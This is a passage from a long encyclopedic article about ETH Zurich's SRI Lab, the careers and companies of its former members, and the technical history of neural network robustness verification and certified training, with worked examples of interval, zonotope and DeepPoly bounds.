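# Graduates of ETH Zurich's SRI Lab and Their Influence on Trustworthy AI

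## The lab and where its graduates went

The Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab is a research group in the computer science department of ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal technical university. Professor Martin Vechev leads it. The group first built tools that find errors in ordinary software. From 2018 it applied the same methods to neural networks, the systems behind image recognition and chatbots. Its doctoral students and postdocs wrote several of the early programs that could prove how a network behaves instead of only testing it. Many have since left, some for universities and more for companies, most of which Vechev helped start.

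Vechev's field is program analysis, which covers methods for working out what a program can do without running it on every input. According to *Prof. Martin Vechev*, a profile from INSAIT, the research institute he founded in Sofia, he earned a doctorate at Cambridge and worked at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in New York from 2007 to 2011 before coming to ETH Zurich. In 2016 the group was still called the Software Reliability Lab, and in the conference profile *Martin Vechev* he listed his research interests as program analysis, program synthesis, concurrency and machine learning for programming languages.

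The SRI Lab came to trustworthy AI through machine learning for programming languages. Headlines in its news archive begin with synthesis and concurrency in 2012, turn to statistical models of code by the middle of the decade, and reach the certification of deep learning in 2018. According to Timon Gehr's page at the lab, he helped write the 2018 certification paper with Matthew Mirman, Petar Tsankov and Swarat Chaudhuri, a visitor from Rice University.

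Program analysis was a close technical fit for neural networks, because a trained network is itself a plain program: a long sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions such as ReLU, which is max(0, x). It has no pointers or shared memory, two of the things that make ordinary programs hard to analyse. The difficulty is that a network is large and nobody wrote it, so a reviewer has no line of code to check for the mistake. The wider field has borrowed less from programming-language research than it might have. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), argue that researchers put efficient algorithms first and treated the programming-language side as secondary or unimportant.

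### What a proof about a classifier involves

Take a classifier that reads a handwritten digit from a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. For an image x the network computes ten scores, f₀(x) to f₉(x), and answers with the digit whose score is highest. Suppose it correctly answers 7. A person would still see a 7 if every pixel grew slightly lighter or darker, and the network ought to agree. *Local robustness* is the exact form of that wish: the classifier gives the same answer for every input within a set distance of a given input. If each pixel may change by at most 0.1, the condition is

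f₇(x′) − fⱼ(x′) > 0 for every digit j other than 7, and every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 0.1 at each pixel i.

The difference on the left is the margin. A tester looks for an image that makes it negative, either at random or with an attack that uses the network's gradients to lower the margin. One such image refutes the property, but a million failed attempts don't prove it, because there are too many images to try. Even if each pixel could take only its lowest and highest allowed values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶.

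*Neural network verification* means proving that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set, or finding an input for which it does not. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property it is given. A sound but incomplete verifier will sometimes return "unknown" for an image on which the network is in fact robust, which is annoying but safe. An unsound verifier can give a false guarantee, which is worse than no guarantee.

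The lab's approach grew out of *abstract interpretation*, the analysis of all possible runs of a program at once by computing with simple shapes that enclose every reachable value. A network small enough to check by hand is enough to show how it works and where it loses information. Let two pixels have the values a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, each free to move by 0.1, so that a lies in [0.4, 0.6] and b in [0.2, 0.4]. The network has two hidden neurons and a single margin m:

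- h₁ = max(0, a − b)
- h₂ = max(0, a + b − 0.5)
- m = h₂ − h₁ + 0.2

The simplest shape is an interval for each value. Since a − b ranges from 0 to 0.4, h₁ lies in [0, 0.4], and similarly h₂ lies in [0.1, 0.5]. Together, these bounds put m in [−0.1, 0.7]. Because the lower end is negative, the verifier must return "unknown".

Yet the property holds. Neither max changes its input in these ranges, so a cancels out and m equals 2b − 0.3, which is always at least 0.1. The interval bound of −0.1 is too low because interval analysis treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated. It pairs the largest h₁, which requires a = 0.6, with the smallest h₂, which requires a = 0.4, and no image has both values of a.

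An enclosure of this kind is a *relaxation*, a simpler set that contains the true set of a network's values and makes a proof easier to compute but less precise. One obvious remedy is to split the problem. If the range of a is cut into four equal slices, intervals give a lower bound of 0.05 on each slice, which finishes the proof. This is a small example of *branch and bound*, but in a real network the number of cases can grow very quickly. The other obvious remedy is to choose a shape that keeps track of how neurons vary together, which takes more computation at every layer.

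To evaluate a whole classifier, researchers repeat this process on a test set and report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which robustness is proved. For example, if a network classifies 970 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack breaks 120 of those, and a verifier proves 700 robust, certified accuracy is 70%. The true share of correct and robust answers is between 70% and 85%, because neither the attack nor the verifier could settle 150 of the images.

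All of this concerns the network as a mathematical function. In a product, the network runs as code on a chip inside a larger system. Komendantskaya and colleagues list the step from the verified network to its actual implementation as one of the unsolved problems.

### The people

In March 2026, the SRI Lab's list of former members had 19 names. It mixed doctoral graduates with postdocs and gave no thesis years. It still listed Sasa Misailovic, who came to the lab from MIT as a postdoc, as an assistant professor at the University of Illinois, though the university was calling him an associate professor by August 2025. It also omitted Jingxuan He and Marc Fischer, who both have doctorates from ETH Zurich. The table below uses newer pages where they exist. A dash marks an unconfirmed year or a doctorate from outside the lab.

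| Person | Role in the lab | Thesis | First recorded post afterwards | Latest confirmed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselin Raychev | Doctoral student | by 2017 | DeepCode, co-founder | Chief architect, LogicStar (March 2026) |
| Gagandeep Singh | Doctoral student, jointly with Markus Püschel | 2020 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Assistant professor there (July 2026) |
| Pavol Bielik | Doctoral student | – | LatticeFlow, co-founder | Chief technology officer there (March 2026) |
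| Timon Gehr | Doctoral student | 2022 | Postdoc at the lab | Senior scientist at the lab (March 2026) |
| Matthew Mirman | Doctoral student | – | anarchy.ai, founder | Chief executive there (March 2026) |
| Maximilian Baader | Doctoral student | – | Postdoc at the lab | Same post (March 2026) |
| Mislav Balunović | Doctoral student | – | Invariant Labs | Researcher, ETH Zurich and INSAIT (2025) |
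| Mark Niklas Müller | Doctoral student | 2024 | Postdoc at the lab | Chief technology officer, LogicStar (2026) |
| Jingxuan He | Doctoral student | 2024 | Postdoc, UC Berkeley | Same post (April 2026) |
| Marc Fischer | Doctoral student | 2025 | Invariant Labs, co-founder | Snyk (June 2025) |
| Petar Tsankov | Postdoc | – | LatticeFlow, co-founder | Chief executive there (January 2026) |

Singh and Gehr worked on proving properties of neural networks. Mirman, Balunović and Müller worked on training networks so that such proofs succeed, and Müller also helped run the field's yearly competition. Fischer, Balunović, Jingxuan He and Tsankov worked on securing AI agents, AI-written code and deployed models.

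Seven of the ten doctoral students in the table (Singh, Gehr, Bielik, Jingxuan He, Fischer, Balunović and Müller) first wrote a master's thesis at the lab, according to the SRI Lab's thesis page, and four of those theses won the ETH Medal. Müller took the most unusual route, through aerospace engineering and a placement with the Mercedes Formula One team, according to an SRI Lab profile.

Singh is the only one of the eleven with a professorship. Singh's personal page, *Gagandeep Singh*, lists Püschel and Vechev as doctoral supervisors and describes the FOCAL Lab, a group at Illinois that works on formal guarantees for AI systems. A page at the university's Siebel School of computing, also titled *Gagandeep Singh*, lists Singh's courses from autumn 2021, including one on trustworthy AI every autumn from 2022 to 2025. It also lists Singh's 2021 Reynolds award, a prize for doctoral dissertations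 from the programming-languages branch of the ACM, the main American computing society. Singh shared the award that year. Benjamin Bichsel, another SRI Lab graduate, later won it for work on quantum programming.

Gehr, Raychev and Jingxuan He each received the ETH Medal for an outstanding dissertation. The lab also lists Raychev as a winner of the ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award, but in a news item from the time it reported an honorable mention, which is probably right.

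Jingxuan He's thesis, *Machine Learning for Code*, is dated September 2024. The announcement for the talk *Security*, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore on 10 April 2026, still lists Jingxuan He as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley with the security researcher Dawn Song.

The lab lists Balunović as co-founder and chief technology officer of Invariant Labs, but the company's team page gives that title to Luca Beurer-Kellner and does not list Balunović. On the personal page *Mislav Balunović*, Balunović refers in the past tense to time at a startup securing AI agents and lists ETH Zurich and INSAIT as current employers. Balunović most likely had an early role at the company and then returned to research. The main product of that return is MathArena, a benchmark that tests language models on problems from newly held mathematics competitions, so that the answers cannot already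 be in their training data. In *MathArena* (2025), Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

### The companies

The first company was DeepCode, which Vechev co-founded with Raychev as chief technology officer and Boris Paskalev as chief executive. Its software learned to detect errors and security flaws in programs. Snyk, a software security company, bought DeepCode in 2020, and the product is now called Snyk Code. INSAIT says it brings Snyk more than $100 million a year in recurring revenue, but that figure deserves some caution because INSAIT has close ties to the founders and gave it in an article about their next venture.

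Tsankov, Bielik and Vechev started LatticeFlow in 2020 and raised $2.8 million in an early funding round. The company, now LatticeFlow AI, assesses other firms' AI systems for risk and regulatory compliance. On 21 January 2026 LatticeFlow AI (2026) announced its purchase of AI Sonar, a Dublin company whose software finds the AI systems an organisation is using, including ones its managers do not know about. CloudSphere sold the company on undisclosed terms, according to MergerLinks' *LatticeFlow AI completed the acquisition of AI Sonar from CloudSphere* (2026).

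Invariant Labs, which builds safeguards for AI agents, spun out of ETH Zurich in 2024. Fischer ran it, with Vechev and Florian Tramèr, another ETH professor, as advisers. Fischer was then still a doctoral student, or close to it, since the bibliography *Marc Fischer* dates the thesis, on extending a statistical certification method to new uses, to 2025. Snyk (2025) announced its purchase of the company on 24 June 2025, with Fischer and the team joining Snyk's research arm. SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025) reported that the price was undisclosed.

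LogicStar, also from 2024, builds agents that reproduce and fix software bugs without supervision. It reunites the DeepCode founders, with Paskalev as chief executive, Raychev as chief architect and Vechev as adviser. Müller is chief technology officer. The venture firm Northzone led its first funding round, of €2.9 million, and The Recursive's *LogicStar, a Spin-Off from INSAIT and ETH Zurich* lists angel investors from DeepMind, Spotify and Snyk among the backers. The round closed in February 2025 and was still its only recorded round in August 2026, according to Tech.eu's *AI agent for fully autonomous software maintenance* (2026).

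Mirman's company, Anarchy Labs, differs from the others in ownership and attitude. It makes open tools for running language models, and its mission statement describes "hackers who've grown tired of AI safety rhetoric". This is surprising from someone who helped invent the training of provably robust networks, though the complaint is about locked-down commercial services rather than proofs.

Six of the eleven people in the table now work at companies and five at universities or research institutes. On the lab's full list, with Balunović's entry corrected, a slightly higher share (11 of 19 former members) work outside academia. Most of the eleven work at organizations connected to Vechev. Five of the six in industry are at a company he co-founded or at the buyer of one, and three of the five in research are at ETH Zurich or INSAIT. Only Singh, Jingxuan He and Mirman work elsewhere.

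The work done in universities and companies also differs by subject. Singh and Gehr, who did much of the early work on verification, stayed in universities. The companies sell bug-finding, bug-fixing, risk assessments and guards for agents. By their own descriptions, none has neural network verification as its main product, although Müller spent most of a doctorate on it.

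## Singh and Gehr: proving properties of neural networks

Interval analysis failed on the two-pixel network above because it ignored the fact that both hidden neurons depend on the same pixel. Between 2018 and 2022, Gagandeep Singh, Timon Gehr and their co-authors built a series of verifiers at ETH Zurich. Much of the progress from one to the next came from tracking more of these dependencies while keeping the computation feasible. Gehr worked on AI2, DeepZ and DeepPoly. Singh worked on DeepZ and all the later verifiers in the series, then continued this research at Illinois.

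### AI2 and DeepZ

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) enclosed a network's values in zonotopes. In a zonotope, each value is a centre plus multiples of noise terms that range from −1 to 1, and different values can share a noise term. The two pixels become a = 0.5 + 0.1ε₁ and b = 0.3 + 0.1ε₂. The hidden neurons are then 0.2 + 0.1ε₁ − 0.1ε₂ and 0.3 + 0.1ε₁ + 0.1ε₂. The ε₁ terms cancel in the margin, leaving 0.3 + 0.2ε₂, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. This is the exact range.

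That example is easy because neither ReLU changes its input. When a ReLU's input can be negative or positive, no zonotope captures the output exactly. AI2 cut the zonotope at zero, set the negative part to zero, and wrapped both pieces in a new zonotope. This step is sound, but it adds points that the network cannot reach.

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on ten handwritten digits from MNIST and ten small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They let any pixel within δ of full brightness become brighter, independently of the others. Six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, gave 60 properties per network. On a digit network with nine layers and 1,800 neurons, AI2 proved 11 of the 60 properties using intervals and 43 using zonotopes. It could also analyse convolutional networks, the usual design for images, with 53,000 neurons. Those runs took up to a minute and a half on digits and up to an hour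 on photographs. These results are now of historical interest, and brightening was a mild test even in 2018. In the paper's example of an 8, only 84 of the 784 pixels could change.

The ReLU step was AI2's weak point. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced it with a formula made for ReLU and called the new verifier DeepZ. If the input h lies between l (negative) and u (positive), the output becomes

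λh + μ + με, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

where ε is a new noise term. On a graph, this is the band between two parallel lines that has the smallest area while still containing the ReLU. The formula needs no cutting or joining, and its cost grows only in proportion to the number of noise terms.

DeepZ proved 97% of its test cases on a digit-recognition network with 88,500 hidden neurons, in an average of 133 seconds, when every pixel could change by up to 0.1. But the network was trained with DiffAI, a method by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev that makes networks easier to verify. On a smaller DiffAI network, the share proved fell from 97% to 37% when the permitted change rose from 0.1 to 0.3.

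### DeepPoly: two lines per neuron

DeepPoly, the best known of these verifiers, dropped the requirement that the two lines be parallel. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, bound a ReLU whose input h can take either sign by

λh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), with λ either 0 or 1.

The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). For negative h the true output is 0, and the line is at or above 0 because h is at least l. For positive h the true output is h, and the line is at or above h because h is at most u. The lower line never exceeds the true output for either λ. DeepPoly picks λ = 0 when u ≤ −l and λ = 1 otherwise, because that leaves the smaller area between the lines. If h cannot change sign, the rule is exact.

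The other half of the method is back-substitution. To bound how large a neuron's value can be, DeepPoly writes it in terms of the previous layer. It then replaces each neuron in that layer with its upper line if its coefficient is positive, or its lower line if negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain, then substitutes their ranges. Waiting until the end to do this means that terms from the same input can cancel.

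Part of the paper's own running example shows the gain. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let

- h₁ = x₁ + x₂
- h₂ = x₁ − x₂
- y = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂)

Both h₁ and h₂ lie in [−2, 2], so each ReLU is at most 2, and intervals give y ≤ 4. With l = −2 and u = 2, DeepPoly's upper line is 0.5h + 1. Substituting back gives

y ≤ 0.5h₁ + 1 + 0.5h₂ + 1 = 0.5(h₁ + h₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel. DeepZ has the same upper line and also gives an upper bound of 3, but its lower line is 0.5h, so its lower bound on y is −1. DeepPoly's lower line here is 0, which is right.

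DeepPoly has to work back through the network again for every neuron. In a network with L layers of at most n neurons, the work for one neuron grows as n²L. It would take far more work to keep both lower lines, 0 and h. A neuron that adds up ten such ReLUs would then have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lower bounds after a single layer, and the number would keep multiplying in later layers.

Back-substitution also helps when comparing outputs. In the full version of the example, one output lies in [1, 5.5] and the other in [0, 2]. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which output is larger. DeepPoly treats the difference as one more neuron, substitutes back, and finds that the first output exceeds the second by at least 1.

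In tests on up to 100 images from each collection, with every pixel allowed to change by up to ε, DeepPoly usually beat DeepZ. On a digit network with 1,810 neurons and ε = 0.01, DeepPoly proved 69% of cases and DeepZ 46%, and DeepPoly ran up to four times faster on that network. On the network with 88,500 neurons, both proved 97% at ε = 0.1, but DeepPoly took 400 seconds per image and DeepZ took 133. DeepZ proved slightly more on one DiffAI network at ε = 0.2, 79% to DeepPoly's 78%, although Singh and colleagues describe DeepPoly as always more precise than its competitors. Any λ between 0 and 1 would be sound, and the value that gives the smallest area at one neuron may not give the best bound at the output.

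The same paper has the first proof of robustness to rotation with interpolation, where each pixel of the rotated image blends several original pixels. The team proved that a small network recognises one image of a 3 at every angle from −45 to 65 degrees, even after each pixel's value changes by up to 0.001. A single enclosure for all angles was too loose, so they split the range into 220 slices of half a degree. The proof for this one image took about eight minutes.

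### kPoly and PRIMA: several neurons at once

No choice of lines would have brought the bound in the example below 3. DeepPoly's upper line is already the tightest that one neuron allows on its own, and the remaining error comes from treating the two ReLUs separately. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, therefore bounded small groups of neurons jointly. For the two ReLUs here, their method finds the extra constraint

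2·ReLU(h₁) + 2·ReLU(h₂) − h₁ − h₂ ≤ 2.

Since 2·ReLU(h) − h = |h|, the constraint is equivalent to |h₁| + |h₂| ≤ 2. This always holds here, because |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. Rearranging the original constraint gives y ≤ 1 + (h₁ + h₂)/2 = 1 + x₁ ≤ 2. This bound is exact because the network outputs 2 at x₁ = 1.

| Method | What it knows about the two ReLUs | Range for y |
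|---|---|---|
| Intervals | A separate range for each | 0 to 4 |
| DeepZ | Two parallel lines for each | −1 to 3 |
| DeepPoly | Two lines for each, not always parallel | 0 to 3 |
| Joint constraint | How the two vary together | 0 to 2 (exact) |

Finding such constraints takes a lot of computation. For a group of k neurons, the verifier, called kPoly, goes through all 2ᵏ combinations of signs and computes the convex hull of the results, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The computation needed for each hull can also grow exponentially with k. A linear-programming solver then looks for the worst case under all the constraints.

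On a digit network with 1,800 neurons and ε = 0.015, DeepPoly proved 259 of 950 cases in about a second each. kPoly proved 506 but took nearly eight minutes per case. In a more controlled comparison on 100 cases from a small convolutional network, kPoly proved 20 when it treated neurons singly and 35 when it grouped them. Grouping helps most on ordinary networks, where simple bounds are loose. On a network of 107,496 neurons already trained for provable robustness, kPoly raised the count only from 243 to 245 of 290.

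With *PRIMA*, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation needed for the hulls. Their method builds a shape slightly larger than the exact hull from lower-dimensional pieces, which keeps the worst-case complexity polynomial. It can process up to a hundred times as many groups as kPoly, and it also works for smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh. PRIMA verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks. The team also verified a self-driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes. According to *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification*, both kPoly and PRIMA select groups by empirical rules and can spend time on redundant ones, whose constraints already follow from those of other groups.

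The lab collected this work in ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks, a public tool that includes kPoly and PRIMA. Seidlitz (2021) reports in *Breakthroughs in Automated Formal Reasoning Lead to Gagandeep Singh's Prestigious Dissertation Award* that people in universities and industry use ERAN and ELINA, the numerical library behind DeepZ and DeepPoly. GPUPoly, a later version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, kept the same precision and ran much faster on most networks, according to the slides for *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*.

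### Who deserves the credit

Neural network verifiers existed before AI2. In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella demonstrated abstraction on a network with only six neurons. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which, unlike AI2, is complete. It extends the simplex algorithm, a classic method for linear optimisation, to handle ReLUs.

Gehr and colleagues compared AI2 and Reluplex with a limit of one hour per property. On digit networks of up to 600 neurons, both tools proved roughly the same properties. On a network with 1,200 neurons, AI2 proved 57 of 60 properties and Reluplex proved 3; with 1,800 neurons, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex none. AI2 scaled better by giving up completeness. It also cannot find counterexamples, whereas Reluplex found some on the largest network.

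DeepPoly's claim to priority is weaker. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN, which also bounds each neuron with an upper and a lower line and adapts the slopes to the neuron's range. CROWN covers ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and arctan. It extends Fast-Lin, which some of the same researchers had developed earlier and which matches DeepZ's precision on ReLU networks. The CROWN paper came out in late 2018 and the DeepPoly paper in January 2019. The DeepPoly paper cites Fast-Lin but not CROWN, which is consistent with the two groups having worked independently. Singh and colleagues write in the kPoly paper that DeepPoly and CROWN have the same precision. Both groups therefore deserve credit for the idea of carrying linear bounds back to the input, and a later verifier that uses it isn't necessarily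 based on the ETH work.

The ETH approach was more distinctive in how it established soundness. Abstract interpretation requires a rule for each type of layer and a proof that the rule never loses a reachable value. Once each rule is proved, the analysis is sound for any network built from those layers, and a researcher can switch to a new shape without starting again. AI2 could therefore run with intervals, zonotopes or more general polyhedra, although polyhedra took several days on even the smallest networks.

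The group also accounted for rounding errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a verifier may compute a margin as slightly positive when it is really slightly negative, which would invalidate its guarantee. DeepZ and DeepPoly prevent this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step. Singh and colleagues point out that Reluplex and Fast-Lin lacked this protection. The ETH group also contributed the joint constraints of kPoly and PRIMA, which have no counterpart in CROWN's neuron-by-neuron bounds.

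### Singh's group at Illinois

A proof applies to one network and one set of inputs. Developers retrain, repair and compress their networks, and each change can invalidate the proof. Singh's group at Illinois worked on reusing parts of earlier proofs, and he lists papers on proof transfer and proof sharing from 2022 and on incremental verification from 2023. Reuse is possible because these proofs consist of an enclosure for each layer. If the enclosure for a new image fits inside one that an earlier proof showed leads to a safe output, the remaining layers need no new work. If a developer changes only the last layers of a network, the enclosures for the earlier layers remain valid.

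Other work concerns errors in the verifiers themselves. The proofs that DeepPoly's rules are sound take up several pages, and small mistakes are easy to make. For instance, when λ = 1, DeepPoly's lower line goes below zero. Singh and colleagues warn that recording 0 as the lowest possible output, which seems natural because a ReLU is never negative, would break an assumption that the rest of the analysis relies on.

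ConstraintFlow, from 2024, is a small programming language for writing such rules. Avaljot Singh, a doctoral student advised by Gagandeep Singh and Charith Mendis, describes it as a way to specify a verifier and check its soundness automatically. A 2025 paper by the same group, *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, develops the checking method, called ProveSound. For DeepPoly's ReLU rule, such a checker must prove that the two lines enclose max(0, h) for every possible l, u and h, so the result holds for all networks. This work directly addresses part of the complaint by Komendantskaya and colleagues that the field had neglected programming languages.

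*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) is a monograph of about 160 pages that covers much of the field. Its eight authors include Sasa Misailovic, the former SRI Lab postdoc, and Huan Zhang of CROWN, who is now also at Illinois, so the book combines the two rival lines of research from 2018. They write that current methods can handle networks with millions of neurons or more than 100 layers, far beyond AI2's 53,000 neurons. They also acknowledge that most proofs concern the neighbourhood of a particular test input. A rule for all inputs would be stronger, but it is hard to write for images or text because a single pixel or word fragment has no clear meaning.

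Language models make this problem worse, and they are now a large part of the group's work. According to Singh, the group released frameworks in 2024 for measuring how well language models comprehend knowledge and for certifying bias in their answers. Its June 2025 preprints include a certified training method that accounts for later compression, and attacks on AI agents. SynCode, which a machine-learning journal accepted in May 2025, uses a formal grammar to guide a language model as it writes code. The grammar can guarantee only the form of the output, so a program with valid Python syntax may still delete the wrong file.

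DeepPoly's kind of proof is hard to apply to a commercial chatbot. It needs the network's weights, which many companies keep secret, and a numerical range for each input, which suits pixels much better than sentences. Singh and colleagues note that a specification can instead describe a probability distribution over inputs. The guarantee can then be statistical. If a tester draws 50 prompts at random from a fixed distribution and finds no biased answers, the true rate of biased answers is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. This is useful when the model's weights are secret, but it covers only prompts from that distribution and doesn't rule out biased answers to them.

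## Mirman, Balunović and Müller: verifiable training and the verification competition

Singh and Gehr mostly made verifiers more precise. Mirman and Balunović made networks easier to verify instead, and Müller worked on both.

A verifier can fail to prove that an ordinarily trained network is robust for two reasons. The network may not be robust, or it may be robust but the verifier's bounds on its values loosen so much from layer to layer that the final bound is too loose to prove it. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) point out in *CTBENCH* that the error of interval bounds grows exponentially with depth.

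Adversarial training, the standard defence, deals only with the first problem. At each step it attacks the current network and trains on the altered images. Mao and colleagues trained a seven-layer network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Attacks could change each colour value by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, a limit usually written 2/255. The network classified 88.67% of the unaltered test images correctly, and 72.41% under a strong attack. Its certified accuracy was about zero, judging by the first ten images, none of which the verifier could certify in 1,000 seconds. The sample is small, but at that pace all 10,000 test images would take nearly four months.

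### Training on the verifier's bound

Training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce a loss L, which is high when the correct class scores poorly. For robustness, the loss that matters is the worst one in the permitted region, so the aim is to find

min over θ of the average, over training images x with label y, of max L(f(x′), y) for x′ within ε of x.

Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification. An attack finds one bad input, so its loss can only be too low. Certified training uses an upper bound instead. The usual loss is

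L = log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)),

where mⱼ is the margin of the correct class over class j. Replacing each margin with its proven lower bound gives a number at least as large as the true worst-case loss.

In the earlier two-pixel network, the margin is 0.3 for the original image and 0.1 in the true worst case, while interval analysis gives a lower bound of −0.1. With two classes, the corresponding losses are 0.55, 0.64 and 0.74, and certified training reduces the third, which comes from the interval bound. Pixel a affects only that bound, so lowering its weight in both hidden neurons from 1 to 0.9 raises the bound from −0.1 to −0.08 and leaves the true worst case at 0.1. Many such steps produce a network on which interval bounds, though crude, work well.

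Mirman, Gehr and Vechev introduced DiffAI in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018). AI2 analysed networks after training, but DiffAI made the analysis differentiable and ran it during each training step, so gradient descent could improve the bounds directly.

Researchers credit different papers for the interval version. Mao and colleagues credit both Mirman's paper and one by Sven Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind, while *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) credits only Gowal's. Mirman's paper appeared at a conference in July 2018 and Gowal's came out that October, so Mirman's group deserves a share of the credit. Gowal's group made training more stable by gradually widening the region over hundreds of passes through the data.

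Interval training also shrinks weights that the network needs for accuracy. In CTBench, the seven-layer network reaches 91.27% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, but only 67.49% with interval training at 2/255.

Balunović and Vechev tried to recover some of that accuracy in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (2020). Their method, COLT, moves the attack from the input image into the network's hidden layers. It encloses the values that can reach a hidden layer in a zonotope, searches that shape for the point that most increases the loss, and trains the later layers on it. It then freezes another layer and repeats the process deeper in the network. Some of these points correspond to no real image, but they can still make a proof fail. COLT reached 78.4% standard and 60.5% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 51.7% and 27.5% at 8/255.

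In *Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need* (2023), Müller, Eckert, Fischer and Vechev described SABR, which returned to intervals but computed them over a smaller region. SABR first attacks the image to find an approximately worst input. It then takes a box of radius λε around that input, shifting the box if necessary to keep it within the permitted region, and computes intervals for it. Setting λ = 1 gives interval training on the full region, and λ = 0 gives adversarial training.

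The SABR loss is not a true upper bound, because a worse input may lie outside the small box. This doesn't weaken the final guarantee, since a sound verifier checks the whole region after training. At 2/255, the team reported 79.24% standard and 62.84% certified accuracy.

Intervals work best here even though they are the least precise relaxation. Training with tighter relaxations usually produces worse networks. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) repeat an explanation from Jovanović, a co-author of MN-BaB, that tighter bounds can jump as the weights change, which makes them hard for gradient descent to optimise.

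### How much of the progress was tuning?

Each method has many settings, and researchers often tuned their own method more carefully than the ones they compared it with. CTBench, from Vechev's group and INSAIT, put the main methods in one code library and tuned them all. The team also found errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network.

The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10.

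| Method | Source of figures | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | Published 2020 | 78.4 / 60.5 | 51.7 / 27.5 |
| Interval training | Published 2021 | 66.8 / 52.9 | 48.9 / 35.0 |
| Interval training | Retuned 2024 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 |
| SABR | Published 2023 | 79.2 / 62.8 | 52.4 / 35.1 |
| SABR | Retuned 2024 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 |
| AD-CERT | Published 2026 | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 |
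| MTL-IBP | Published 2026 | 83.5 / 66.0 | 57.2 / 35.5 |

At 2/255, SABR's lead over interval training in certified accuracy fell from a published 10.0 points to 7.6 after retuning, so most of the gain was real. At 8/255, the published lead was only 0.2 points, and it fell to 0.1. SABR's remaining advantage there is about four points of standard accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues, who are independent of ETH, took the objection further. Any of these methods can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single pair of figures is weak evidence of which is better. They tried 300 combinations of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs. SABR improved by more than a point on both measures at 2/255, and an older method, CROWN-IBP, gained nearly six points of standard accuracy. They concluded that progress at 8/255 had stalled.

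They also criticised choosing settings by their results on the test images, a common practice that CTBench followed. Test results were always worse when they chose settings on separate images, so the figures in the table are probably somewhat too favourable.

The two newest methods both combine intervals with attacks. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains a student network to match an adversarially trained teacher while also reducing the student's interval loss. MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss. MTL-IBP's latest figures come from networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained for a verification competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

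The best certified result at 8/255 comes from SortNet, which is outside this line of work but which Melis and colleagues include for comparison. It reaches 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% standard accuracy. SortNet doesn't use ReLUs, and its design limits how much its output can change when its input changes.

### Two theorems about intervals

Members of the lab proved two theorems about interval analysis that seem to conflict. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020), Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates f closely under interval analysis. For any box in the region, interval analysis of the network gives a lowest and highest value within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box.

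In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), Mirman, Baader and Vechev then proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness condition on those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

A small example shows how both can be true. Put three points on a line at −2, 0 and 2, with label A for the middle one and B for the others. Regions of radius r around them don't overlap if r is below 1. For some c between 0 and 1, let

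g(x) = ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(−x − c),

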